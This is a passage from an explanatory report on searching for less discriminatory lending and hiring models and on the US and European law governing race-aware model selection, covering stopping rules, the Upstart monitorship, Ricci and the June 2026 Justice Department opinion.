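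This result is a weak excuse for not searching, because only the last small amount of disparity is hard to remove. Laufer and colleagues argue that if a court ignores improvements smaller than some minimum, ε, a firm can find a close approximation to the best model in a manageable time, which grows at most in proportion to n³/ε for n people. Both results assume that the firm knows the true repayment rates, but in practice it has to estimate them from limited data.

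For simple models, a lender can sometimes find the best one exactly. Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun used integer programming for this in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). Integer programming is a way of optimizing choices that must be whole numbers, such as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. They applied it to linear models, which multiply each of an applicant's details by a weight and add up the results. In outline, the problem is to

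minimize |s_A − s_B|, subject to FPR ≤ a and FNR ≤ b

where s_A and s_B are the two groups' approval rates, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of good borrowers rejected, and a and b are the highest error rates the lender will accept. The computer looks for the weights that solve this problem. A typical solver divides the possible models into batches and calculates the smallest gap that any model in a batch could have. It discards the batch if it has already found a model with a smaller gap. When no batches remain, the lender has the least discriminatory linear model for those records, along with proof that no other linear model does better.

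Such a proof would be stronger evidence for a defendant than an unsuccessful search. But it covers only one type of model, one set of inputs and one set of records, so the gap may differ for new applicants.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a significance test to account for limited data. The test assumes that no alternative model could improve accuracy for either group, or fairness, without worsening another of these three measures. A plaintiff would need strong enough data to reject that assumption, which fits the plaintiff's burden at the third step. Failing to reject it would not prove that the lender had the best model.

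### What retraining achieves

Laufer and colleagues also tested one of the simplest searches, training the same type of model repeatedly and keeping the one with the smallest gap. They used the Adult dataset, a set of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. For each new model, they either drew a new random sample of the training data or changed the seed, the number that determines the software's random choices.

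In each search, Laufer and colleagues used one set of records to choose the model with the smallest gap out of 100 candidates, then measured that model on another set. They repeated this 2,000 times for each method. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 candidates. Utility is again the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

| Type of model and search | Change in gap | Change in utility | Chosen model also had the smallest gap on new records |
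|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −1.1 points | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |

All four searches reduced the gap by a statistically significant amount, and the two random forest searches also raised utility. The decision tree's loss of utility was not significant. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, no search made a significant difference.

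These gains are modest. If the hypothetical lender approved enough additional people in group B to narrow Model 2's 20-point gap by 4.5 points, the model's impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.74, which is still below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

The last column shows that, with random forests, the search usually rejected a model that turned out to have a smaller gap on new records. An honest developer will often do this, so Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms for it.

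A developer can also compare different types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes doing this before searching within one type, and uses mortgage lending as its example. That seems sensible, because in the Adult data the random forest had both the highest utility and the widest gap of the three types, a difference that retraining within one type would not have revealed.

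### When can a developer stop?

Hays and colleagues developed a stopping rule to answer the complaint that a search could go on forever. The developer sets a threshold, γ, by dividing the cost of training one more model by the value it places on narrowing the gap by one point. It should keep searching as long as it expects the next model to narrow the gap by more than γ.

That expected gain is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The developer knows neither number, but it can calculate an upper limit for each. The improvement cannot exceed the best gap so far, u, because a gap cannot fall below zero. After t models, where t is at least 2, the limit on the chance is

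p = 1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the risk of error that the developer accepts. The search stops when u × p falls below γ.

Suppose the lender accepts a 5% risk of error, and each new model costs as much as the lender would pay to narrow the gap by one point. The lender starts with Model 2's 20-point gap and gradually reduces it to 15 points by retraining.

| Models trained | Smallest gap so far | Limit on the chance of improvement | Limit on the expected gain |
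|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 100% | 20 points |
| 10 | 17 | 44% | 7.5 |
| 50 | 16 | 13% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 15 | 7.4% | 1.1 |
| 113 | 15 | 6.7% | Just under 1.0 |

The lender can stop after 113 models, when the expected gain from another model is guaranteed, with at least 95% probability, to be no more than one point. It does not have to choose the number in advance. If it could safely assume that better models are at least as rare as worse ones, it could halve the limits in the last column and stop soon after the fiftieth model.

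The rule guarantees that further searching is not worthwhile, but the search as a whole can still cost more than it gains. In the example, the lender has spent the equivalent of 113 points to remove five. This hardly matters if models are cheap to train. Hays and colleagues estimated a computing cost of about $0.00004 per model in their experiments. At that rate, even if the lender set γ at a hundredth of a point and had to train some 19,300 models, the total would be less than a dollar. But searching this cautiously could be unaffordable if each model takes a team weeks to train.

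The guarantee also requires every model to come from the same random training procedure. Because the smallest measured gap is usually partly due to chance, the proof assumes that chance contributes at least as much to later results as to earlier ones.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on data about incomes, employment in Alabama and mortgages in New York, with three types of model. For each combination, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The selection gap between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from training another was only hundredths of a point in every case. In several cases, it was extremely small after fewer than ten. The rule generally stopped tens of models later than necessary, and later still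 with logistic regression and with the mortgage data.

The 20-point range looks far more promising than the gains in the Adult experiment partly because it compares the extremes among thousands of models, while the Adult gains compare the best of 100 with the average. The range also came from small samples. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less, and large lenders can have millions of records.

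The stopping rule covers only the procedure the developer chose to repeat. A lender could retrain a badly designed model 113 times and correctly certify that the next attempt would not help. Hays and colleagues present the certificate as one part of a wider review that would also cover, for example, the model's inputs.

### How lenders search in practice

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, mostly in private. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this work. The sample included no small lenders or state regulators, and the interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test.

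Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. A typical team first rates how much a model could affect customers. It then checks the inputs for protected traits and close substitutes. For the riskiest models, it also measures gaps in approvals or scores. Outside mortgages, lenders generally do not record race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses. One engineer said testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators accepted this.

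If the team finds a large gap, it usually tries "drop-one" analysis: removing one input, retraining the model, and repeating with the next input. Several interviewees considered the method outdated. When a model has hundreds of overlapping inputs, the remaining ones may supply much of the information that was removed. A few firms trained thousands of models with different designs and, among those that performed within 1–2% of the original, chose the one with the smallest disparity.

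Other firms accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee had worked with modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC (a measure of how well a score ranks good borrowers above bad ones) as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet reject a similar loss when accepting it would reduce a disparity. That inconsistency could hurt a lender's case in a lawsuit.

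Business executives usually made the final decision, and fair lending staff could only advise them. Many firms also kept group data from the people who built the models because they feared disparate treatment claims. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it.

The interviewees said supervision was the main reason for all this work. Financial regulators can inspect lenders routinely, whereas the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. One bank lawyer said the bank searched for alternatives and documented the results more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of concern about lawsuits.

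Supervision led to better models, but also to paperwork. Regulators gave little guidance on how to search, so some firms experimented while others wrote memos defending the model they already had. One engineer saw a big difference between showing that you tried and wanting to find a better model. If the interviewees are right about what motivated lenders, many searches will probably become less thorough now that the bureau has withdrawn, even where borrowers can still sue.

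### The dispute over Upstart's accuracy

Upstart runs a lending platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans. Its model uses information about applicants' education, and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, were concerned that this disadvantaged people of colour. In December 2020, Upstart and the two groups appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

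The monitor found that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, its threshold for requiring a search. It tried many combinations of inputs and training settings and compared two alternatives in detail. The first row of the table uses Upstart's confidential measure of error, which covers both defaults and early repayments.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Cautious alternative | Bolder alternative |
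|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | At least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor, Relman Colfax, based the acceptable amount of extra error on how uncertain the original model's performance was. It estimated that uncertainty from a five-part test, in which the developer trains a model on four-fifths of the records, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until each fifth has been used for testing. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so on similar data it would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it deployed the model, so an alternative within the same range should also meet the company's needs.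 Of the two alternatives, only the more cautious one qualified.

Upstart objected that this would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and it relied on accuracy to attract money from lenders and investors. It preferred to test both models on the same records and measure the difference directly.

Upstart has the better statistical argument. Suppose the original model's errors in five tests are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and an alternative's error is five points higher every time. The standard error of the original's average is about seven points, so the alternative would pass the monitor's test even though it did worse on every set of records. The range is wide because some borrowers are harder to predict than others, which affects both models. The monitor's range also depends on the number of tests. With the 15 or more tests that Upstart normally ran, the monitor calculated a range closer to five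 points, which would halve the permitted loss even though Upstart's business needs had not changed.

The monitor argued more persuasively that a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. It trained simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the original's on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and the alternative was more accurate on two of five portions of the later data. The monitor interpreted this result cautiously because it had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs. It also found that the cautious alternative predicted defaults about as well as Upstart's model, so most of the lost accuracy was probably in predicting early repayment, which affects investors' profits but not whether borrowers can afford their loans.

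Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use its method on future models rather than adopt a particular alternative model. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but not the tolerance for lost accuracy. Upstart also developed a search technique in which a second model looks for disparities and helps reduce them. It planned to use the technique to reduce approval gaps only when the impact ratio was below 0.80, citing operational costs. The monitor did not verify how well the technique worked.

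Relman Colfax accepted that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that a firm will rarely adopt an alternative model if it requires the alternative to perform as well as the original. Developers train the original to do well on a particular measure, so alternatives tend to do slightly worse on it.

A judge would probably find the 3.6% fall in expected profit easier to assess than either side's error calculations. But that figure assumes that the original model's predictions were correct. The monitor's analysis suggested that those predictions overstated the risk of default. If so, some of the lost profit might not be real.

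## May a developer use race or sex to reduce a disparity?

American employers may use race and sex to check whether a model produces a disparity, but they may not adjust applicants' test scores or cutoffs because of those traits. If several models each apply the same formula to every applicant, choosing the one with the smallest disparity is probably lawful. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion casts doubt on that, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case that may settle part of the question. European law also permits testing and restricts preferences, but it makes holding data on race harder.

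The most direct ways to reduce a disparity carry the most legal risk. To pass the four-fifths rule with Model 2's score, the hypothetical lender would approve 80 of the 100 applicants in group B who score 30% and reject all 400 applicants in group A with the same score. Any of those 400 applicants could use the lender's own records to prove disparate treatment.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

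In the 1980s, many state employment offices gave job seekers a federal aptitude test and reported each person's percentile within their own racial group, a practice critics called race-norming. Suppose scores follow bell curves and group B's average is one standard deviation below group A's. An average applicant from B would outscore only 16% of group A, but race-norming would put that applicant at the 50th percentile, the same as an average applicant from A.

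Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs, or "otherwise alter the results" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The wording has no exception for reducing a disparity.

It has no exception for accuracy either. In the earlier example of biased supervisors, a score of 60% meant a 60% chance of being a good worker in group A and a 75% chance in group B. An employer that raised group B's 60% scores to 75% would correct an error, but it would also be adjusting scores by group. The safer remedy is to fix the ratings or replace the test for everyone.

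Courts have sometimes allowed different standards for men and women on physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could require more push-ups of male trainees than of female trainees if the two standards were equally hard to meet. That reasoning depends on physiological differences between the sexes, so a developer could not rely on it to justify separate cutoffs by race.

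The ban covers only employment tests, and the statute doesn't define them. A cautious employer would assume that a résumé-scoring model counts as one. For loans, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, so separate cutoffs would be risky there too.

### *Ricci* and the timing of a change

New Haven discarded the results of its firefighters' exams rather than rescoring them. It did so after learning that all ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white, as were seven of the nine eligible for captain. The other two were Hispanic. The city argued that it was only trying to avoid a disparate impact lawsuit.

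The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the city, holding that discarding results because of the successful candidates' race is disparate treatment unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. A large gap in pass rates was not enough. The Court added that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it certainly may not discard the whole test for the same purpose.

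The majority also wrote that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The firefighters had studied for months under rules the city had announced, and the city discarded the results once it knew who had done well. A developer who compares models before anyone has applied is in a much better legal position.

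Replacing a model after deployment is harder to classify. In *Maraschiello v. Buffalo* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed a city to replace its police promotion exam, even though a white captain who ranked first on the old list lost his chance of promotion. The court distinguished a general overhaul of the exam from a reaction to who scored highest on one test. By that reasoning, a lender could replace its model for future applicants but should not reopen decisions it has already made.

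Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority in *Ricci* but wrote separately that the Court had only postponed the question of whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional. He thought they often required employers to base decisions on racial outcomes. He acknowledged that the law might be defended as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" hidden intent to discriminate, but he doubted this defense because an employer with innocent motives could still be liable.

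### Five techniques, from testing to separate cutoffs

The legal risk generally rises as race or sex gets closer to the decision about a particular person.

| Technique | Where the developer uses race or sex | Risk of a US disparate treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring disparities | In the test report | Low |
| Removing a weak input or correcting a biased target for everyone | To find the problem | Low |
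| Choosing between equally accurate models | To compare the models | Low to moderate, and in dispute |
| Adding a fairness penalty in training | To set the model's weights | Moderate, and largely untested |
| Separate cutoffs, adjusted scores or lotteries by group | In individual decisions | High; the 1991 Act bans score and cutoff changes for employment tests |

Measuring a disparity does not in itself deny anyone a job. The Office of Legal Counsel still objects that federal guidelines bring race into nearly every employment decision, because employers often cannot know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it. But employers also need the figures to defend themselves. Labour economists and lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) advised firms to keep monitoring, although the economists had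 seen fewer new clients asking for broad audits in recent years. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states list data collection among the ways an organization can make sure its practices are fair.

Removing an input that predicts nothing is also easy to defend, because the employer's reason for the change applies to every applicant. The same goes for replacing a biased target, as when researchers retrained a hospital's model to predict illness instead of cost.

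A fairness penalty is harder to place. In training, a developer normally minimizes prediction error. With a penalty, the developer minimizes

prediction error + μ × |s_A − s_B|

where s_A and s_B are the groups' selection rates and μ sets how much the gap matters. The developer needs to know each past applicant's group to calculate the penalty, but the finished model does not take race or sex as an input. Two applicants with identical details get identical scores.

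Supporters can argue that this does not "alter the results" of a test, since no results exist until the developer has trained the model. Opponents can reply that the penalty changes the weights because of race. *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), by Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley, gives an example of how the weights can change. An employer hires on work experience, of which men have more. A model trained to close the hiring gap starts to favour long hair, because more women have it. If long hair is worth two years of experience, a short-haired woman with six years ranks below a long-haired man with five.

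In that example, the penalty in effect creates crude separate cutoffs, and it harms some of the women it should help. A developer can check for this by testing whether the penalized model still ranks people well within each group. If it ranks women less accurately than before, the penalty is probably working through a proxy for sex. If the ranking is as good as before, the developer has a stronger case that the model now uses better job-related inputs.

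A serious argument for separate cutoffs is that a single cutoff is not equally fair to both groups if the score misses more of what makes a good borrower in one of them. Methods that move people between score bins at different rates for each group, such as the one Hsu and colleagues proposed, rest on similar reasoning and raise the same legal problem. A developer might try to defend either approach as affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary, temporary plans to correct imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs.

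That defence is weakening. On 30 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its guidance on such plans, though Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that this does not overturn either ruling. Congress passed the score-adjustment ban after both rulings, so an employer could not safely rely on them to justify separate test cutoffs.

### Is choosing the fairer model itself disparate treatment?

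The closest precedent, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), predates machine learning. Nassau County, New York, was under court orders over its police hiring and gave applicants an exam with 25 sections. Its advisers then looked for a valid combination of sections with a smaller racial disparity and chose nine, which the county used to score everyone. A federal appeals court rejected a claim by white and Latino applicants. It held that wanting to reduce an exam's disparate impact is not the same as intending to discriminate against everyone else, and that the county had not adjusted anybody's score by race.

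A developer who trains 100 models and picks an accurate one with a small gap is doing much the same as Nassau did, usually at an earlier stage, since Nassau's applicants had already taken the exam. However, *Hayden* is ten years older than *Ricci* and binds courts in only three states.

Pauline Kim defends the practice in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that model multiplicity means there is no single correct model, so no applicant has a right to the results of any particular one. Choosing a model with a smaller disparity therefore deprives no one of anything they were owed. On her account, *Ricci* protected people who had relied on an announced process, which applicants cannot have done if the model is not yet in use. Deborah Hellman goes somewhat further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that the law sometimes permits a developer to use race to decide which other information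 to rely on.

The opposing argument concerns the developer's purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court defined discriminatory intent as choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group. A developer who picks a model for its smaller racial gap has chosen it partly because of its effect on racial groups. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) analyses race-aware design as affirmative action, which the law allows only within limits. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination against the group that loses places if their purpose is to change the racial balance.

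The Supreme Court has not resolved this question. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it held that two universities acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. The decision rested on Title VI and the Equal Protection Clause, which binds public bodies. Neither directly governs hiring by most private firms, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that Title VII uses similar words. The ruling makes it harder to defend a model that takes race as an input, but it did not decide whether an institution may choose a race-neutral rule because of the results it expects.

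The Court will now consider part of that question. It agreed on 19 October 2026 to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, according to PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research group. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that parents in Maryland say the county designed its admissions policy for four selective schools to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. A court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether people who say a race-neutral policy targets them must show that it harmed their group disproportionately.

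Suppose the lender replaces Model 2 with the equally accurate model that approves 550 people in group A and 450 in group B. Group A loses 50 approvals, but it still makes up 55% of approved borrowers, compared with half of applicants. Under the test the Maryland parents failed, a rejected applicant from A could not show the necessary harm. If the Court drops that requirement, the lender's reason for switching models would matter much more.

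Montgomery County is a public body, so a ruling would not automatically apply to private firms. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests a ruling could still affect disparate impact law in employment. Until there is one, *Hayden* and the passage on test design in *Ricci* make Kim's position the better reading of existing law, at least where the models are equally accurate and the developer chooses between them before deployment. A developer who gives up accuracy to reach a particular racial share is closer to what the Court has condemned.

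### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, issued its opinion on 9 June at the EEOC's request. It concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII's disparate impact provisions is unconstitutional and proposed a narrower reading. It did not declare the provisions unconstitutional as written.

The office argues that nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who face liability for effects will watch their racial results and adjust decisions to improve them. It says the government may not discriminate by race or press private employers to do so on its behalf. It concludes that the law would work as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" if liability did not depend on likely intent. The office's main example is *Ricci*.

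*Ricci* also shows a limit to the argument, because New Haven lost. An employer that responds to a disparity by taking jobs from the people who would otherwise have got them already faces liability. Employers can also lawfully reduce their risk by validating a test or replacing a bad one. In lending, there has been pressure in both directions, and many firms kept group data from their modellers for fear of disparate treatment claims.

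The office wants courts to "update" *Griggs* in line with *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about electoral districts, so that a disparity would matter only as evidence of probable intent. In *Callais*, the Supreme Court held that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits certain voting rules with discriminatory results, imposes liability only when circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Challengers must also offer an alternative map that meets all of the state's legitimate aims "just as well".

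It also quotes *Allen v. Milligan*, the June 2026 decision on Alabama's maps, on resolving the tension between certain claims and "our colorblind Constitution". The office added, in square brackets, the words that apply the quotation to Title VII.

The office then sets three conditions for liability:

- An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that ordinary requirements are job-related.
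- The plaintiff must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- The plaintiff's alternative must be equally effective, including in cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement should prevail.

The list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high school diplomas, both of which the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. Under the office's reading, an employer that imposed the same requirements as Duke Power would start with a presumption in its favour. An employer could defend a predictive model even more easily, since almost any model that predicts something useful is rational and helpful.

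The third condition would settle most disputes about small losses in accuracy. If it applied to lending, Upstart could have refused even the monitor's cautious alternative, because that model lowered expected profit by 3.6%.

But suppose an employer uses one model and could switch to another that is equally accurate, costs the same and has a much smaller racial gap. The office says that refusing an equally effective alternative supports an inference of intentional discrimination. It also says that a neutral choice made to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination. The employer therefore risks a charge of intentional discrimination if it keeps its model, and also if it switches because of the gap. The opinion does not explain how to avoid both risks, and the situation may be common because of model multiplicity.

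### Replies to the opinion and its legal force

A group of former EEOC leaders responded to the office's opinion on 1 July. By Husch Blackwell's account, they argue that Title VII has never been limited to motive, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the office relies on Scalia's concurrence, which no other justice joined, while ignoring how the majority in *Ricci* reconciled the two halves of the statute. They also say the office offers no evidence that employers feel pressured to make decisions based on race. They warn that employers could use the opinion to justify unvalidated AI screening tools.

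The National Women's Law Center's reply, *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), adds that a disparity alone has never been enough to win a case and disputes the use of *Callais*, which concerned voting and the Fifteenth Amendment. In a forthcoming essay, Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The state attorneys general defend the doctrine more generally, writing that civil rights laws "do not pit some people against others".

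That last claim is too optimistic, and the white firefighters in New Haven would have disputed it. The argument from the statute's text is much stronger. In 1991 Congress set out the steps by which a plaintiff proves disparate impact, and intent is not one of them. The office says it is choosing a permissible reading that avoids a constitutional problem, but a court would have to add a good deal to the statute's words to reach that reading.

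Supporters think the present Supreme Court may do so. Morenoff's *Disparate-Impact Liability* argues that commentators who accepted *Griggs* "have always been wrong". A 2026 post on Reason's law blog, *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, calls the opinion "earth-shattering" and predicts that the EEOC will sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims. A developer that advertises a fairness adjustment by race could be an obvious target.

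The opinion binds federal agencies (National Law Review, *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact*, 2026), but it is not a court ruling, so judges must still follow *Griggs* and the 1991 Act. In March 2026 a federal court in California rejected a different opinion from the same office, on funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The opinion does not address age discrimination, because the Constitution treats age differently from race.

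No court appears to have adopted the office's reading of Title VII. The nearest ruling came in September, when a federal judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain disparate impact rules against Louisiana entities (Dickerson, 2026, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*). Those rules were Title VI regulations, so the decision has little bearing on a doctrine that Congress wrote into Title VII. An employment lawyer told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the department may be looking for a suitable case to take to the Supreme Court. A good candidate would be a case in which an employer had a rational business reason but lost because the judge demanded stricter validation.

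### Positive action in Europe

EU law lets member states adopt "positive action" to offset disadvantages linked to a protected trait, but the Court of Justice has narrowly limited hiring preferences. *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Poe and El Mestari, 2024) traces these limits through four cases about women in public employment.

| Case | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
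| *Kalanke* (1995) | Automatic priority for an equally qualified woman | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same priority, unless an individual assessment favours the man | Lawful |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Reserved training places and guaranteed interviews for qualified women | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Priority for a sufficiently qualified candidate over a better qualified one | Unlawful, even if the difference is small |

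Separate cutoffs for hiring look most like the rule in *Abrahamsson*, since they select people with lower scores over people with higher ones. A model that automatically broke ties in favour of women would resemble the rule in *Kalanke*. A model used only to decide whom to interview might be easier to justify under *Badeck*, if everyone it adds is qualified.

Poe and El Mestari go further and compare any adjustment aimed at equal selection rates to a quota. The comparison fits methods that override a model's best predictions, but it fits less well when an employer chooses between equally accurate models, because the employer gives up no merit it can measure. They class voluntarily removing neutral criteria that cause a disparity as a softer form of positive action, which European law treats more leniently. They also caution that the four cases concerned sex, and that scholars disagree about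 how far the same limits apply to other traits.

Britain allows an employer to prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group only if the candidates are equally qualified. In *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), the force treated all 127 applicants who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then gave priority to underrepresented groups. An employment tribunal found that this discriminated against a white heterosexual man because the applicants were not of equal merit. An employer that sorted scores into very wide bands and treated everyone in a band as tied could expect the same ruling.

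### Sensitive data under the AI Act

A European developer may struggle even to measure a racial disparity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The regulation doesn't list sex or age as sensitive traits, so a developer can usually test for those disparities more easily.

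The AI Act adds an exception. Article 10(5) of the 2024 text allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions are demanding:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data, secures it and controls who has access.
- No other party receives it.
- The developer deletes it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.
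- The developer's records explain why the processing was necessary.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, in the same package that postponed the high-risk duties. Member states' governments wanted to keep the strict necessity test. A developer of a hiring or credit model should therefore plan to meet that test.

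Article 10(5) lifts a restriction on data, but its word "correct" does not authorize decisions by race. The equality directives still govern how the model treats applicants. A bank could use ethnicity data to find that one input causes most of a gap and then drop that input for everyone, but separate cutoffs by ethnicity would still be direct discrimination unless they qualified as positive action.

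An exception in Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organizations process data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but explicitly not to make decisions about a particular person. A British lender could therefore use the exception to test Model 2, but not to run it with a different cutoff for group B.

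## Can one model pass wherever it is deployed?

A developer cannot promise that its model will comply with discrimination law wherever customers use it. The impact ratio depends on each customer's cutoff and on who applies. The business necessity defence also depends on the customer, because Title VII requires a practice to be job-related for the particular position. For example, a score that predicts who will be good at selling cars may be useless for choosing mechanics.

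### One score, three employers

Suppose a developer sells the same hiring score to three employers. The scores follow bell curves of equal width in groups A and B, but B's average is half a standard deviation lower. Each employer applies one cutoff to everybody. If the cutoff is c standard deviations above A's average, the selection rates are

s_A = 1 − Φ(c) and s_B = 1 − Φ(c + 0.5)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point.

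| | Lenient employer | Middling employer | Selective employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Selected from B | 78% | 31% | 3.7% |
| Impact ratio | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Gap with 1,000 applicants per group | 7.2 standard deviations | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Gap with 100 applicants per group | 2.3 standard deviations | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Only the lenient employer passes the four-fifths rule. As the cutoff rises, group B makes up a smaller share of the people above it. With this score, an employer passes only if it selects at least about 81% of group A, and an employer with far more applicants than jobs can't do that.

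With 100 applicants per group, a significance test gives the opposite ranking, because only the lenient employer's gap exceeds two standard deviations.

Whether a model passes also depends on the applicant pool. Suppose the middling employer opens a second office in a city where B's applicants average only 0.2 standard deviations below A's. With the same cutoff, it would select 42% of B's applicants there, for a ratio of 0.84, so the new office would pass even though the original one fails.

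### Counting the groups

Real applicants fall into more than two groups. Suppose an auditor records two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups. Comparing each group with the one that has the highest selection rate takes one comparison for sex, six for race and 13 for the 14 combinations of race and sex, or 20 in all. Comparing every pair takes 113.

Combinations of race and sex are worth checking because a gap between them may not show up in the totals for each race and each sex. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and an employer selects 60, 40, 40 and 60, respectively. Both races and both sexes have a selection rate of 50%, yet Black men are selected at two-thirds the rate of white men.

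Courts disagree about whether such a gap is grounds for a lawsuit, so the same gap might support a claim in Houston but not in Dublin. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal trial court refused to let Black women combine race and sex in one claim. In *Jefferies v. Harris County* (1980), a federal appeals court allowed it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Parris* (2016) that a combination of traits is not a separate ground of discrimination if neither trait alone would support a claim.

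Small groups make the statistics unreliable. Suppose an employer selects 10% of applicants and treats a group of 20 people exactly like everyone else. The employer still has a 39% chance of selecting at most one of them, which would produce an impact ratio of 0.5 or lower. And if the employer really does disfavour the group, the data may not be enough to prove it. Even selecting nobody from the group would not be statistically significant, because that would happen by chance 12% of the time.

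Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. If a model treats every group equally and the auditor uses the usual 5% significance level, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance. The auditor could divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold from about two standard deviations to about three. But with that threshold and 100 applicants per group, none of the three employers above would have a significant gap, even though the score puts group B at a real disadvantage.

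### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published an analysis of the model's code and results. It reported that the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros, consulted academics and asked welfare recipients for feedback. The model used 15 inputs, none of which was explicitly a protected trait, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection.

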